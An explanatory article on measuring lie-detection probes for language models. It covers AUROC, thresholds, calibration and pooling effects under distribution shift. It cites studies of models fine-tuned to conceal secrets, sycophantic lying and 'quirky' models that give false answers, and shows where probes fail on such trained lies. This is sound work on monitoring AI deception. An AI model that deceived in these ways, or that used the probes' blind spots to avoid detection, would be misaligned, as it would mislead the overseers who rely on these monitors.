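# AUROC, accuracy and calibration for judging language model probes on new data

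## What a probe outputs and what can change on new data

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers first used probes to find out which properties of a text, such as grammatical ones, a network represents. More recently, they have tried to build probes that detect lies by separating true statements from false ones, or honest replies from lies, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie when it is false and the model believes it to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. Much of the older work simply distinguishes true statements from false ones.

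People who use a probe will eventually apply it to text unlike its training text, where it often performs worse, even if its earlier results were excellent. One common measure of a deception probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn lie scores higher than a randomly drawn honest example; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1 on data like their training data, but the best of the five reached only 0.722 on two other collections of lies pooled together. Other common measures are accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, and calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others because of how it produces its output.

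### From activations to a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the model adds to those numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from Meta, one statement at a time, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and recorded the activation vector of 4,096 numbers for the statement's last token at layer 12. They chose the last token because Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had found information about a statement's truth there. They chose layer 12 because the vectors for true and false statements were furthest apart at that layer, relative to the spread within each group.

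A linear probe turns the activation vector x into one number, the score:

s = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and w·x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. w is also a direction in the space of activations, and w·x measures how far the example is along that direction. The bias b is a single number added to every score. Below, a higher score means "more likely a lie". Bürger and colleagues, like Marks and Tegmark, score truth instead, which amounts to reversing the direction of w.

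Many probes then pass the score through a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and the user may read the result as the probability that the example is a lie. To classify an example, the user picks a threshold t and labels the example a lie if s is greater than t. A threshold of 0 on the score is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability.

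Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a cut in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions from Llama-3.1-8B and kept the answers to which their truth probe gave a probability above 0.5. The share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. The probe passed 80% of the answers, and the published percentages imply that it kept about 93% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. These percentages aren't enough to determine whether a stricter cut would have worked better, because that depends on how well the scores rank the answers.

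There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression chooses w and b together so that the sigmoid of the score gives high probability to the correct training labels. The difference of class means is a simpler method that sets w to the average activation of the lies minus the average activation of the honest examples. Unsupervised search uses no labels. Its best-known form, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which statements and their negations are far apart.

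The methods differ in what they supply besides a direction. Logistic regression also provides a bias, b, and a scale for its probabilities, while the difference of means provides neither. Marks and Tegmark put w·x through a sigmoid without b. This version ignores how widely the scores spread within each class, although the right probability depends on that spread. Their second version corrects for the spread, but they used it only where training and test data came from the same set. Bürger and colleagues gave the same kind of probe a bias by fitting a logistic regression to its one-dimensional scores. Bao and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap and produces no probabilities, so they fitted a sigmoid to its scores afterwards, a procedure known as Platt scaling.

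### Order, threshold and probability

A reviewer who reads the most suspicious replies first and stops when time runs out relies only on the order of the scores. An automatic filter that blocks replies also needs a well-placed threshold. Someone who weighs the harm of a false accusation against that of a missed lie needs accurate probabilities, because an 80% chance of a lie may justify a step that a 30% chance does not.

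Suppose every score s becomes s′ = as + c, where a is a positive number. For any two examples,

s′₁ − s′₂ = a(s₁ − s₂)

and the difference keeps its sign, so the order stays exactly as it was. The verdict does not. The condition s′ > t now means s > (t − c)/a, which is a different cut on the old scores unless a and c happen to cancel. The probability becomes σ(as + c) in place of σ(s). Changing b is the case where a is 1.

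Suppose two replies have scores of −0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0. The sigmoid converts these scores to probabilities of 38% and 62%, and only the second reply counts as a lie. Adding 1 to both scores raises the probabilities to 62% and 82%, and both replies count as lies. Multiplying the original scores by 4 changes the probabilities to 12% and 88% but leaves the classifications the same, because the threshold is 0. The second reply ranks above the first in all of these cases. The order would reverse only if the multiplier a were negative, which happens when a user mistakes which end of w means "lie".

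In practice, a probe's ranking and its probabilities don't always improve together. When Bao and colleagues added worked examples to the prompts for a science quiz and a set of yes/no questions, their logistic-regression probe classified the answers better, but its probabilities got worse. They suspected that the probe was overconfident, which happens when a is too large.

### The ways in which data can change

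The source data are the data the developer used to train and tune the probe, including to choose any threshold. The target data are the different data on which someone then uses the probe. A transferred threshold is one that the developer chose on source data and the user applies unchanged to target data. How it performs there depends on what has changed. Statisticians distinguish changes in the inputs, in the base rate, and in the relation between inputs and labels.

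New inputs, or covariate shift, is the case of a probe that learned from statements about cities and now meets statements about medicine. True and false mean what they did before, but the activations come from another region of the space. A formula from Bürger and colleagues shows how this reaches the score. They approximate the activation of a statement by

x ≈ μ + τ(g + p·h)

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and h are directions: g points from false to true in every statement, while h does so in affirmative statements and points the opposite way in negated ones. Put this into the equation for the score and it splits into two parts:

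s ≈ (w·μ + b) + τ(w·g + p·w·h)

The first part is an offset that true and false statements on a topic share. A new topic has a different μ, and unless w is insensitive to the difference, all the scores on that topic move up or down together, as if b had changed.

Such offsets occur in real activations. On the web page that accompanies their paper, Marks and Tegmark say that they subtract each dataset's mean separately, and that their plots would otherwise show a "translational displacement between the two datasets". This is sensible for studying directions, but it hides a problem that a user of the probe will face. Subtracting the mean of the target data requires a batch of that data, and the mean depends on the proportion of lies in the batch. It is midway between the class means in a balanced batch, but close to the mean of the honest examples when almost all of the batch is honest.

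A probe trained on varied enough data may still work on new data. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, holding out each of the six topics in turn. Logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy and the difference of means 92.2%. Contrast-consistent search averaged 84.8% and varied much more from run to run. Most of the statements followed fixed templates, though, so little besides the topic changed. A change of style can also make a probe's ranking worse. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but were fragile under distribution shift. Training on a wider range of styles brought average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles absent from training.

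A new base rate, or label shift, changes how common lies are but not what lies or honest replies look like. Experimenters often use balanced data, with equal numbers of lies and honest examples, while a company that monitors its own assistant might expect one lie in a thousand replies. The probe's scores rank the replies as well as before, and the same shares of lies and of honest replies exceed any given threshold. But probabilities calibrated on the balanced data are far too high. If a reply has an 80% probability of being a lie when half of all replies are lies, the evidence favors a lie by four to one. When only one reply in a thousand is a lie, the odds before seeing that evidence are 1 to 999, and the evidence raises them to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%.

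Some ways of setting a threshold also assume a base rate. Marks and Tegmark used a baseline that prompted the model instead of probing it, and they set its threshold so that half the statements were labeled true. That is reasonable on balanced data, but on the company's thousand replies the same rule would flag about 500.

The last case is a changed relation between activations and truth, or concept shift. Negation is the classic example. In the formula above, p changes from +1 to −1, so the part of w along h now lowers the scores of true statements relative to false ones. If this effect is larger than that of the part along g, false statements tend to score higher than true ones. Along h itself, Bürger and colleagues measured an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the cause is a feature such as "close association". The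 close association between Beijing and China is present both in the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China" and in its false negation. Bürger and colleagues add that affirmative and negated statements "need slightly different biases", so even for a probe along g, a single threshold is not quite right for both.

The severity of the problem depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, topic by topic. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, an older and smaller model, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success here meant an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar because random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

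For lie detection, the more worrying change is from lies that a prompt requests to lies that training has instilled. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, fine-tuned models to hide something. One model, for example, treats the user as a woman when it translates into French but says it has no idea of the user's gender. The researchers tested a probe built to a design from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, with its threshold set to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary replies. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on trained ones. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest examples, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest examples, but its verdicts at that threshold were barely better than chance.

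The researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, so the method for producing a probe and its threshold failed to carry over, rather than one fixed w. The Apollo-style probe also did poorly when they produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of fine-tuning, so for that probe the kind of lie may matter more than how the model was made to tell it.

In another study, probe performance clearly depended on the kind of lie. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for ordinary truth in Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. They also built a dataset in which the prompt asks for a dishonest speaker, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. A probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28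 on ordinary truth data, well below the chance level of 0.5. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

This last result blurs the textbook distinction. If one direction works for every kind of lie, the activations already contained the needed information, and the change was in how truth related to the particular w learned from a narrow training set. The results in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* may have a similar explanation. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on a set where, as in their training data, the same reply is honest or deceptive depending on the instructions before it. None scored above 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the content of the reply determines whether it is honest. The paper also mentions model size as a possible cause, since Apollo's probe reaches 0.964 on those scenarios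 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### A running example

An invented probe illustrates what each metric measures. On source data, its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for honest examples and 2 for lies, and there are equally many of each. The best threshold is then 1, halfway between the means. At a score of s, the logarithm of the lie curve's height divided by the honest curve's height is s²/2 − (s − 2)²/2 = 2s − 2, so the probability of a lie is σ(2s − 2), where σ is the logistic function. A score of 1 means a 50% probability of a lie, and a score of 2 means 88%.

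The user now moves to target data, for example from cities to medicine, and both mean scores rise by 1.5. Honest examples average 1.5 and lies 3.5, while the spread and the equal mix stay the same. In the notation above, only w·μ has changed, growing by 1.5. This shift is milder than the move to trained lying, which also damaged the ranking.

AUROC should not change, because every score has risen by the same amount. It stays far above 0.5, so the probe's sign is still right and flipping w would be a mistake. Accuracy at the transferred threshold of 1 should fall steeply, and nearly all the errors should be honest examples flagged as lies, because the average honest example now scores above 1. The detection rate alone would look better than before, because more of the lies also score above 1. The best target threshold, which gives the highest balanced accuracy on the target data, has moved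 to 2.5. Using it would fully restore the old accuracy, but a user without labelled target examples has no direct way to find it.

The probabilities should be too high for both honest examples and lies, so measures of calibration should worsen. Detection at a fixed false alarm rate depends on which data the user sets the threshold on. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the source data gives many more than 1% on the target data. If the user resets the threshold so that 1% of honest target examples exceed it, the probe catches the same share of lies as it did on the source data.

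## Measuring how well the scores rank: AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order in which a probe's scores rank the examples. For every possible score threshold, the curve plots the share of lies the probe catches against the share of honest examples it wrongly flags.

### Building the curve and counting pairs

Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three honest examples the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. We start with a threshold above 0.9, where the probe flags nothing, and lower it past one example at a time. At each threshold, we record the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of lies flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of honest examples flagged.

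| Newly flagged example | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 (lie) | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 (lie) | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 (lie) | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 (honest) | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve joins these points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. Each lie moves the curve up and each honest example moves it to the right. The area under the curve consists of three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 2/3, 1 and 1, so it is 8/9, or about 0.89.

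Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three lies and three honest examples make nine pairs, and the lie has the higher score in eight of them. The exception is the lie at 0.4 against the honest example at 0.7. The two methods agree because the column above each honest example is as tall as the share of lies that outscore it, so the area is the average of that share. In general,

AUROC = P(lie scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores tie)

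for one randomly drawn lie and one randomly drawn honest example. A value well below 0.5 often means that the probe's sign is wrong.

On the source data of the running example, the difference between a random lie's score and a random honest example's score is normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On the target data the means still differ by 2, so the AUROC is still 0.92.

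### What AUROC does not register

AUROC stays the same when the scores are shifted, stretched or put through any other strictly increasing function. A researcher can therefore usually compute it from either the raw scores or the sigmoid's probabilities. The two results can differ in single-precision arithmetic, where the sigmoid rounds scores of 20 and 30 to exactly 1 and so creates ties that the raw scores did not have.

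A change of base rate doesn't affect AUROC either, because TPR is calculated only from the lies and FPR only from the honest examples. If each honest example in the table is copied 100 times, the lie scores higher in 800 of the 900 pairs, so AUROC is still 8/9. This holds only if the extra honest examples resemble the old ones. If a company's assistant starts to write a lot of code, there will be more honest replies, but some will be of a new kind and may well rank differently.

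These properties are useful for studying a ranking, but they can mislead when judging a whole detector. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, warn that a model's outputs can shift between validation and test data while the two ROC curves stay identical. (They claim this for any "strictly monotonic" transformation of the outputs, but it must be an increasing one, since a decreasing one turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A.) They color each curve by threshold to show that the same threshold can fall at different places on the two curves. In the running example, the point for a threshold of 1 on the source curve matches the point for a threshold of 2.5 on the target curve. Users have to fix the detector's threshold before seeing the new labels, so a good test AUROC can overstate how well the detector will work.

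Roberts and colleagues also note that AUROC doesn't measure how sensitive the results are to a small error in the threshold. A probe that scores every honest example 0.500 and every lie 0.501 has an AUROC of 1, but an upward shift of 0.001 would give every honest example the score that the lies had before.

They suggest reporting extra numbers alongside AUROC. One is the drift in the detection and false alarm rates between the two datasets, averaged over all thresholds. Another is a table of Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. For normal distributions with equal spread, the distance is the difference between the means. In the running example, the honest target scores are 1.5 away from the honest source scores but only 0.5 away from the scores for the source lies, which is why the old threshold will cause false alarms. Calculating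 these numbers requires labelled target data, and a histogram of the scores for each class in that data would show much the same.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a probe's probabilities are accurate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that, when the labels of different examples are independent, ordering the examples by their true probabilities gives the highest expected AUROC. But any increasing function of those probabilities produces the same order, so a probe can have the highest expected AUROC and still give a probability of 99% when the true probability is 60%.

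### Why pooling datasets distorts AUROC

AUROC stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount, but it can change if only some of the scores shift. This matters when a researcher merges several test datasets and computes a single AUROC, because scores in one dataset may be higher overall than in another. For example, suppose two datasets are the same size and half of each is lies. In the first, every honest example scores 0 and every lie scores 1. In the second, honest examples score 2 and lies score 3. The probe ranks each dataset perfectly, but in the merged data the lies at 1 score below the honest examples at 2. These make up a quarter of all pairs of a lie and an honest example, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

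Pooling datasets can also give a useless probe a high AUROC. Suppose one dataset is 90% honest and another of the same size is 90% lies, and the score only identifies the dataset: 0 for the mostly honest one and 1 for the other. Within each dataset all scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled data, a random lie comes from the second dataset with probability 0.9 and a random honest example comes from the first with probability 0.9, so the lie scores higher with probability 0.81. The two examples come from the same dataset and tie with probability 0.18. Ties count half, which adds 0.09 and brings the pooled AUROC to 0.90.

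Both results follow from one formula:

pooled AUROC = Σ uᵢ vⱼ Aᵢⱼ, summed over all datasets i and j

Here uᵢ is the share of all lies that come from dataset i, vⱼ is the share of all honest examples that come from dataset j, and Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a lie from i outscores an honest example from j. When i = j, Aᵢⱼ is the ordinary AUROC for that dataset. The other terms compare examples across datasets, and an offset between the datasets' scores distorts them. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced the name xAUC for such cross-group terms and used them to compare ranking errors between groups of people. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) splits AUROC in a similar way and warns that the overall figure can be poor even when the model ranks examples well within each cluster.

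In the running example, merging balanced source and target datasets of equal size lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87, because the mean score of honest target examples (1.5) is almost as high as that of source lies (2). If instead 10% of the source examples and 90% of the target examples are lies, the merged AUROC is 0.98, even though the probe's ranking within each dataset hasn't changed.

The same effect occurs in radiology. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated pairs of datasets that each had a chosen AUROC, such as 0.7, then varied the offset and the share of positives in one of them. The pooled AUROC came out too high or too low depending on the mix. At certain combinations the two errors canceled and the pooled AUROC equaled the true one, so a plausible pooled AUROC does not prove that the datasets are on the same scale. *Discrimination,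 Calibration, and Ranking* simulated classification with several classes, each with its own increasing scale. Pooling reduced AUROC by 0.072 on average compared with a weighted mean of the within-class values.

Pooling can reverse a comparison between two probes. A probe that ranks each of two datasets perfectly, but with the offset described above, scores 0.75 on the merged data. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on each dataset and no offset scores 0.9 on the merged data, so it comes out ahead despite being worse on both datasets. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows formally that an advantage within every group does not guarantee an advantage overall.

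Researchers should therefore report AUROC separately for each dataset and, if they want a summary, average the values. That average leaves out comparisons between replies from different datasets, which the pooled figure includes. The pooled figure is appropriate when a user will put replies from all the sources into one queue and read the highest-scoring first. In that case, the mix of sources and lies in the test should match the mix in use. The AUROC of 0.722 quoted earlier for the best of five deception probes came from two pooled collections of lies, so worse ranking within the collections and an offset in scores between them could both have contributed to it.

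Each AUROC also needs a confidence interval, which the bootstrap can provide without assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. The researcher resamples the test lies and the honest examples separately, with replacement, keeping each group at its original size, then computes AUROC on the new sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For an AUROC of 0.92 with scores like those of the running example, 50 lies and 50 honest examples give an interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.97, and 500 of each narrow it to about 0.91 to 0.94. The smaller class limits the precision, so with only ten lies the interval stays wide even if there are ten thousand honest examples.

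If the test set contains many variants of the same statement, the bootstrap should resample whole families of variants, because treating near-copies as independent makes the interval too narrow. To compare two probes, the researcher should use the same resamples for both and compute an interval for the difference in AUROC. The bootstrap can't show the uncertainty for a probe with a test AUROC of 1, because every resample also gives 1 and the interval has no width, however small the test set is.

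### AUROC in tests of probe transfer

Researchers usually report AUROC when testing whether a probe's direction works on new data, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. An influential early example is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned eight open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. On addition problems, for example, the sum Bob treats as correct is the true one with its first digit raised by one. They tested whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts would still identify the truth when the model answered as Bob. Their probes score truth instead of lies, but reversing both the scores and the labels doesn't change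 AUROC.

They tested a shift from truthful to untruthful contexts and a shift from easy to hard questions, where "easy" meant the easiest quarter of a dataset and "hard" the hardest quarter. They expressed the results as the share of a gap in AUROC:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and scored against the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them when only the context changed. With a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.89, this implies an AUROC of about 0.85. When the probe was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, so that both context and difficulty changed, it recovered 75%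 of the gap and had an AUROC of 0.79.

The percentages are easy to misread when the floor is close to the ceiling. On questions about capital cities, where the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, the same method recovered −103% of the gap, even though its AUROC was still respectable at about 0.85. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs before computing the share of the gap recovered. They computed each AUROC within a single dataset, so offsets between datasets couldn't distort the average.

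A supervised probe's performance on the source data did not reliably predict how well it would transfer. Probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers instead of the truth, so the choice of layer mattered. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on source data, minus the chance level of 0.5, was at least 95% of the best layer's AUROC minus 0.5.

AUROC did not show whether anyone could have set a working threshold. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this for a related tool, an anomaly detector that separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. They fitted it only to Alice's easy questions and expected that choosing a threshold might be difficult, because the detector also had to treat Alice's hard questions as normal.

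Cooney and colleagues later got less encouraging results on trained lies, as did Ying and colleagues on sycophantic lies. These results suggest that each probe should be tested on several datasets. A cross-dataset matrix does this systematically, with a row for each training dataset, a column for each test dataset, and an AUROC in each cell. The diagonal shows performance on familiar data, and the other cells show transfer.

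In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built such matrices for detectors of hallucinations, which are wrong or unsupported answers but not necessarily lies. Their detector converts three internal signals at every layer into probabilities over the model's vocabulary and measures how spread out those probabilities are. It passes these measurements, rather than the activations themselves, to a small neural network. They trained it on each of four English question-answering datasets and tested it on all four, alongside two earlier detectors, ICR Probe and SAPLMA.

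| Mean AUROC | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

TriLens's AUROC was 0.110 higher than ICR Probe's on unfamiliar datasets and 0.082 higher on familiar ones, so only 0.028 of its lead comes from its score falling less on unfamiliar data. Reporting only the results on unfamiliar datasets would therefore overstate its robustness. The average also hides some variation between training datasets. TriLens averaged 0.863 on the other datasets after training on SQuAD2, which contains reading-comprehension questions, and 0.826 after training on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions.

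The test was fairly mild, since all the datasets contain English questions and answers and Yang and colleagues balanced the labels in each. They describe the test as a diagnostic and don't claim that the method will work on every benchmark. Because every cell is an AUROC, the matrix would look the same if all the scores within each new dataset shifted by the same amount, even if that amount differed between datasets.

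### Is AUROC a fair way to choose between probes?

The most serious objection to AUROC concerns its use for picking the classifier that will make the best decisions. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that it amounts to judging each classifier by a different standard. Let c be the cost of flagging an honest example and 1 − c the cost of missing a lie, and let π be the base rate of lies. The loss at threshold t is

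L(c, t) = c(1 − π) · FPR(t) + (1 − c)π · (1 − TPR(t))

If the probe's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold on the probability is c. Someone who considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed lie has c = 0.9 and should flag only examples with a probability above 90%. A researcher who doesn't know how bad each kind of error will be can average the minimum loss over many values of c, giving more weight to the more likely values.

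Now suppose the researcher uses the distribution of the probe's own probabilities as the weights. Write f₀ and f₁ for the densities of these probabilities among honest examples and lies, and f for the density in the whole mixture. Calibration means that c = π f₁(c)/f(c). Putting this into the loss cancels f and leaves, twice over, the chance that an honest example outscores a lie. The average loss is therefore

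2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

So AUROC measures expected loss, but with weights that depend on the probe. If a probe gives mostly middling probabilities, its AUROC reflects situations in which the two errors are about equally bad, whereas mostly extreme probabilities make it reflect situations in which one error is far worse. But the harm of a false accusation doesn't depend on which probe made it. Hand compares this to measuring each person's height with a ruler whose units depend on that person's height. His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier.

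Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's conclusion depends on his assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, partly because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen example, and that all cost ratios are equally likely, with the class proportions already taken into account. The expected loss is then

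¼ + (1 − AUROC)/2

which has no weights that depend on the classifier. Put another way, AUROC is a rescaled average of balanced accuracy over all thresholds. In the six-example table, the seven rows have an average balanced accuracy of 2/3. Even a perfect ranking would average only 3/4 on a large dataset, because most of the thresholds are bad ones.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept the derivation but not the premise that every rank is equally likely to be the threshold. They argue that this is a strong assumption, which users of AUROC make without realising. For example, nobody screening for a disease that affects one person in two million wants to flag 90% of the population. They also ask why anyone would draw thresholds at random when a single threshold would minimise the loss at the average cost.

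Both sides agree that AUROC is a coherent measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues are right that it is unrealistic to assume perfect thresholds, especially for probes on new data, where the old threshold may be far off. But assuming that users choose thresholds at random is no more realistic. AUROC is a sound way to compare how well two probes rank a dataset, but it is weak evidence about which will make better decisions.

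Choosing between two probes is easier when one ROC curve is above the other everywhere, because the probe with the higher curve then detects at least as many lies at any false alarm rate. Such cases may be uncommon. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one dataset. When the curves cross, the probe with the higher AUROC can be worse in the part of the curve a user needs, and a probe with a high AUROC may catch few lies at a strict threshold.

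### Precision, recall and the base rate

Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, especially when lies are rare. Recall is another name for TPR. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are lies:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Unlike AUROC, precision (the share of flagged examples that are lies) depends on the base rate π. On the source data of the running example, the probe catches 50% of lies and flags 2.3% of honest examples at a threshold of 2. Its precision is 96% when half the examples are lies but about 2% when one in a thousand is, although the AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. At the lower base rate, a reviewer would read about 46 flagged replies to find one lie.

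Average precision, a common estimate of the area, is the mean of the precision at each lie in the ranking. In the six-example table, the lies are in positions 1, 2 and 4, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average is 0.92. If each honest example appears ten times, the last lie drops to position 13 and the average falls to 0.74. With a hundred copies of each, it falls to 0.68. The AUROC is 8/9 in all three cases.

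Because precision-recall area depends on π, it indicates how much work a detector will create, provided that the test data have a realistic base rate. This dependence also makes comparisons between datasets easy to misread. A random ranking has an expected area close to the base rate, so 0.5 is no better than chance on balanced data but far above chance on data with one lie in a thousand. If a probe's area falls from one dataset to the next, the ranking may have got worse or lies may be rarer. Researchers can separate these explanations by computing precision for both datasets with the same assumed π in the formula above.

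But using precision and recall doesn't solve the problem of moving scores. Roberts and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to the precision-recall curve, which also depends only on the order of the examples once the base rate is fixed. In the running example, where both datasets are balanced, the area under the precision-recall curve is the same before and after the shift.

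## Measuring accuracy at a threshold and finding why it fell

Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the probe. When accuracy falls on new data, the scores of lies and honest examples may overlap more than before, or they may be as far apart as before but with the threshold in the wrong place. Finding out which is useful because a misplaced threshold only has to be changed, while overlapping scores require a better probe.

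### Choosing the threshold

Developers usually call an example a lie when its probability is above 0.5, which for a sigmoid probe means a score above 0. Accuracy at this threshold measures the probe as trained, including its bias b. It means little for a probe without a fitted bias, such as a bare difference of means, because a score of 0 is then an arbitrary point on the scale. The threshold's effect also depends on the proportion of lies in the training data, because logistic regression builds that proportion into b. With nine honest examples for every lie, b ends up about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) lower than on balanced data, unless the developer gives the lies more weight.

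A developer can instead try many thresholds on source data, ideally on examples the probe was not trained on, and keep the most accurate one. Accuracy at this transferred threshold is the accuracy a user would get on new data by following the developer's instructions. In the running example, both rules put the threshold at a score of 1 because the probe's probabilities are correct on balanced source data.

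On real data, a tuned threshold can do worse than the default of 0.5. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a small language model for detecting anomalies in computer logs. Its developers tuned a threshold on three collections of logs and applied it to a fourth. On the fourth, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 43.3% at the default threshold and 28.4% at the tuned one.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 can also mislead when comparing models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tests a way of giving a medical classifier background knowledge from a language model. At 0.5, the method seemed to raise F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data, where the share of positive cases rose from 21% in the source data to about 50% in the target data. The improvement disappeared when every model, including the baseline, used a threshold chosen on source data. Both models would have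 done best at thresholds well below 0.5, but using 0.5 lowered the baseline's F1 more.

Accuracy at the best target threshold is an upper limit on what any single threshold could achieve. It can be misleadingly high on a small sample, because searching over many thresholds will find one that fits chance patterns in the data. If a probe's scores are pure noise, the best threshold still reaches an average balanced accuracy of about 0.56 on 50 lies and 50 honest examples, and 0.52 on 500 of each. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the threshold on half of the labelled target data and measure accuracy on the other half.

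Some papers report too little to show how a probe would do at any of these thresholds. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how models represent different kinds of lies, reports AUROC and recall at a threshold of 0.5. It prioritizes AUROC because it studies representations rather than a finished detector, and acknowledges that a detector in use would need a limit on false alarms. That is a fair reason to prefer AUROC, but recall alone can rise while a probe's classifications get worse. In the running example, this happens at a threshold of 1, where recall rises from 84% to 99%.

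### Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the base rate of lies, π:

plain accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR)

When lies are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the second term. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example: if 95% of a dataset is negative, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is 95% accurate but finds no positive cases. If a company's assistant lies once in a thousand replies, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The probe from the running example, with its source scores and a threshold of 1, catches 84% of the lies but is only 84% accurate on these replies.

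Tuning the threshold for plain accuracy makes the problem worse. When lies make up one in a thousand cases, flagging a case improves plain accuracy only if the evidence favors a lie by more than 999 to 1. In the running example, that puts the threshold at about 4.45, where the probe catches 0.7% of the lies.

Balanced accuracy gives both classes the same weight regardless of their size:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (TPR + 1 − FPR)

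A detector that flags nothing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, as does one that flags everything. A change in base rate alone doesn't affect it, so a fall in balanced accuracy means the detector's scores have changed. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy for their lie detectors, but note that thresholds are so unstable that changing the layer can greatly alter recall.

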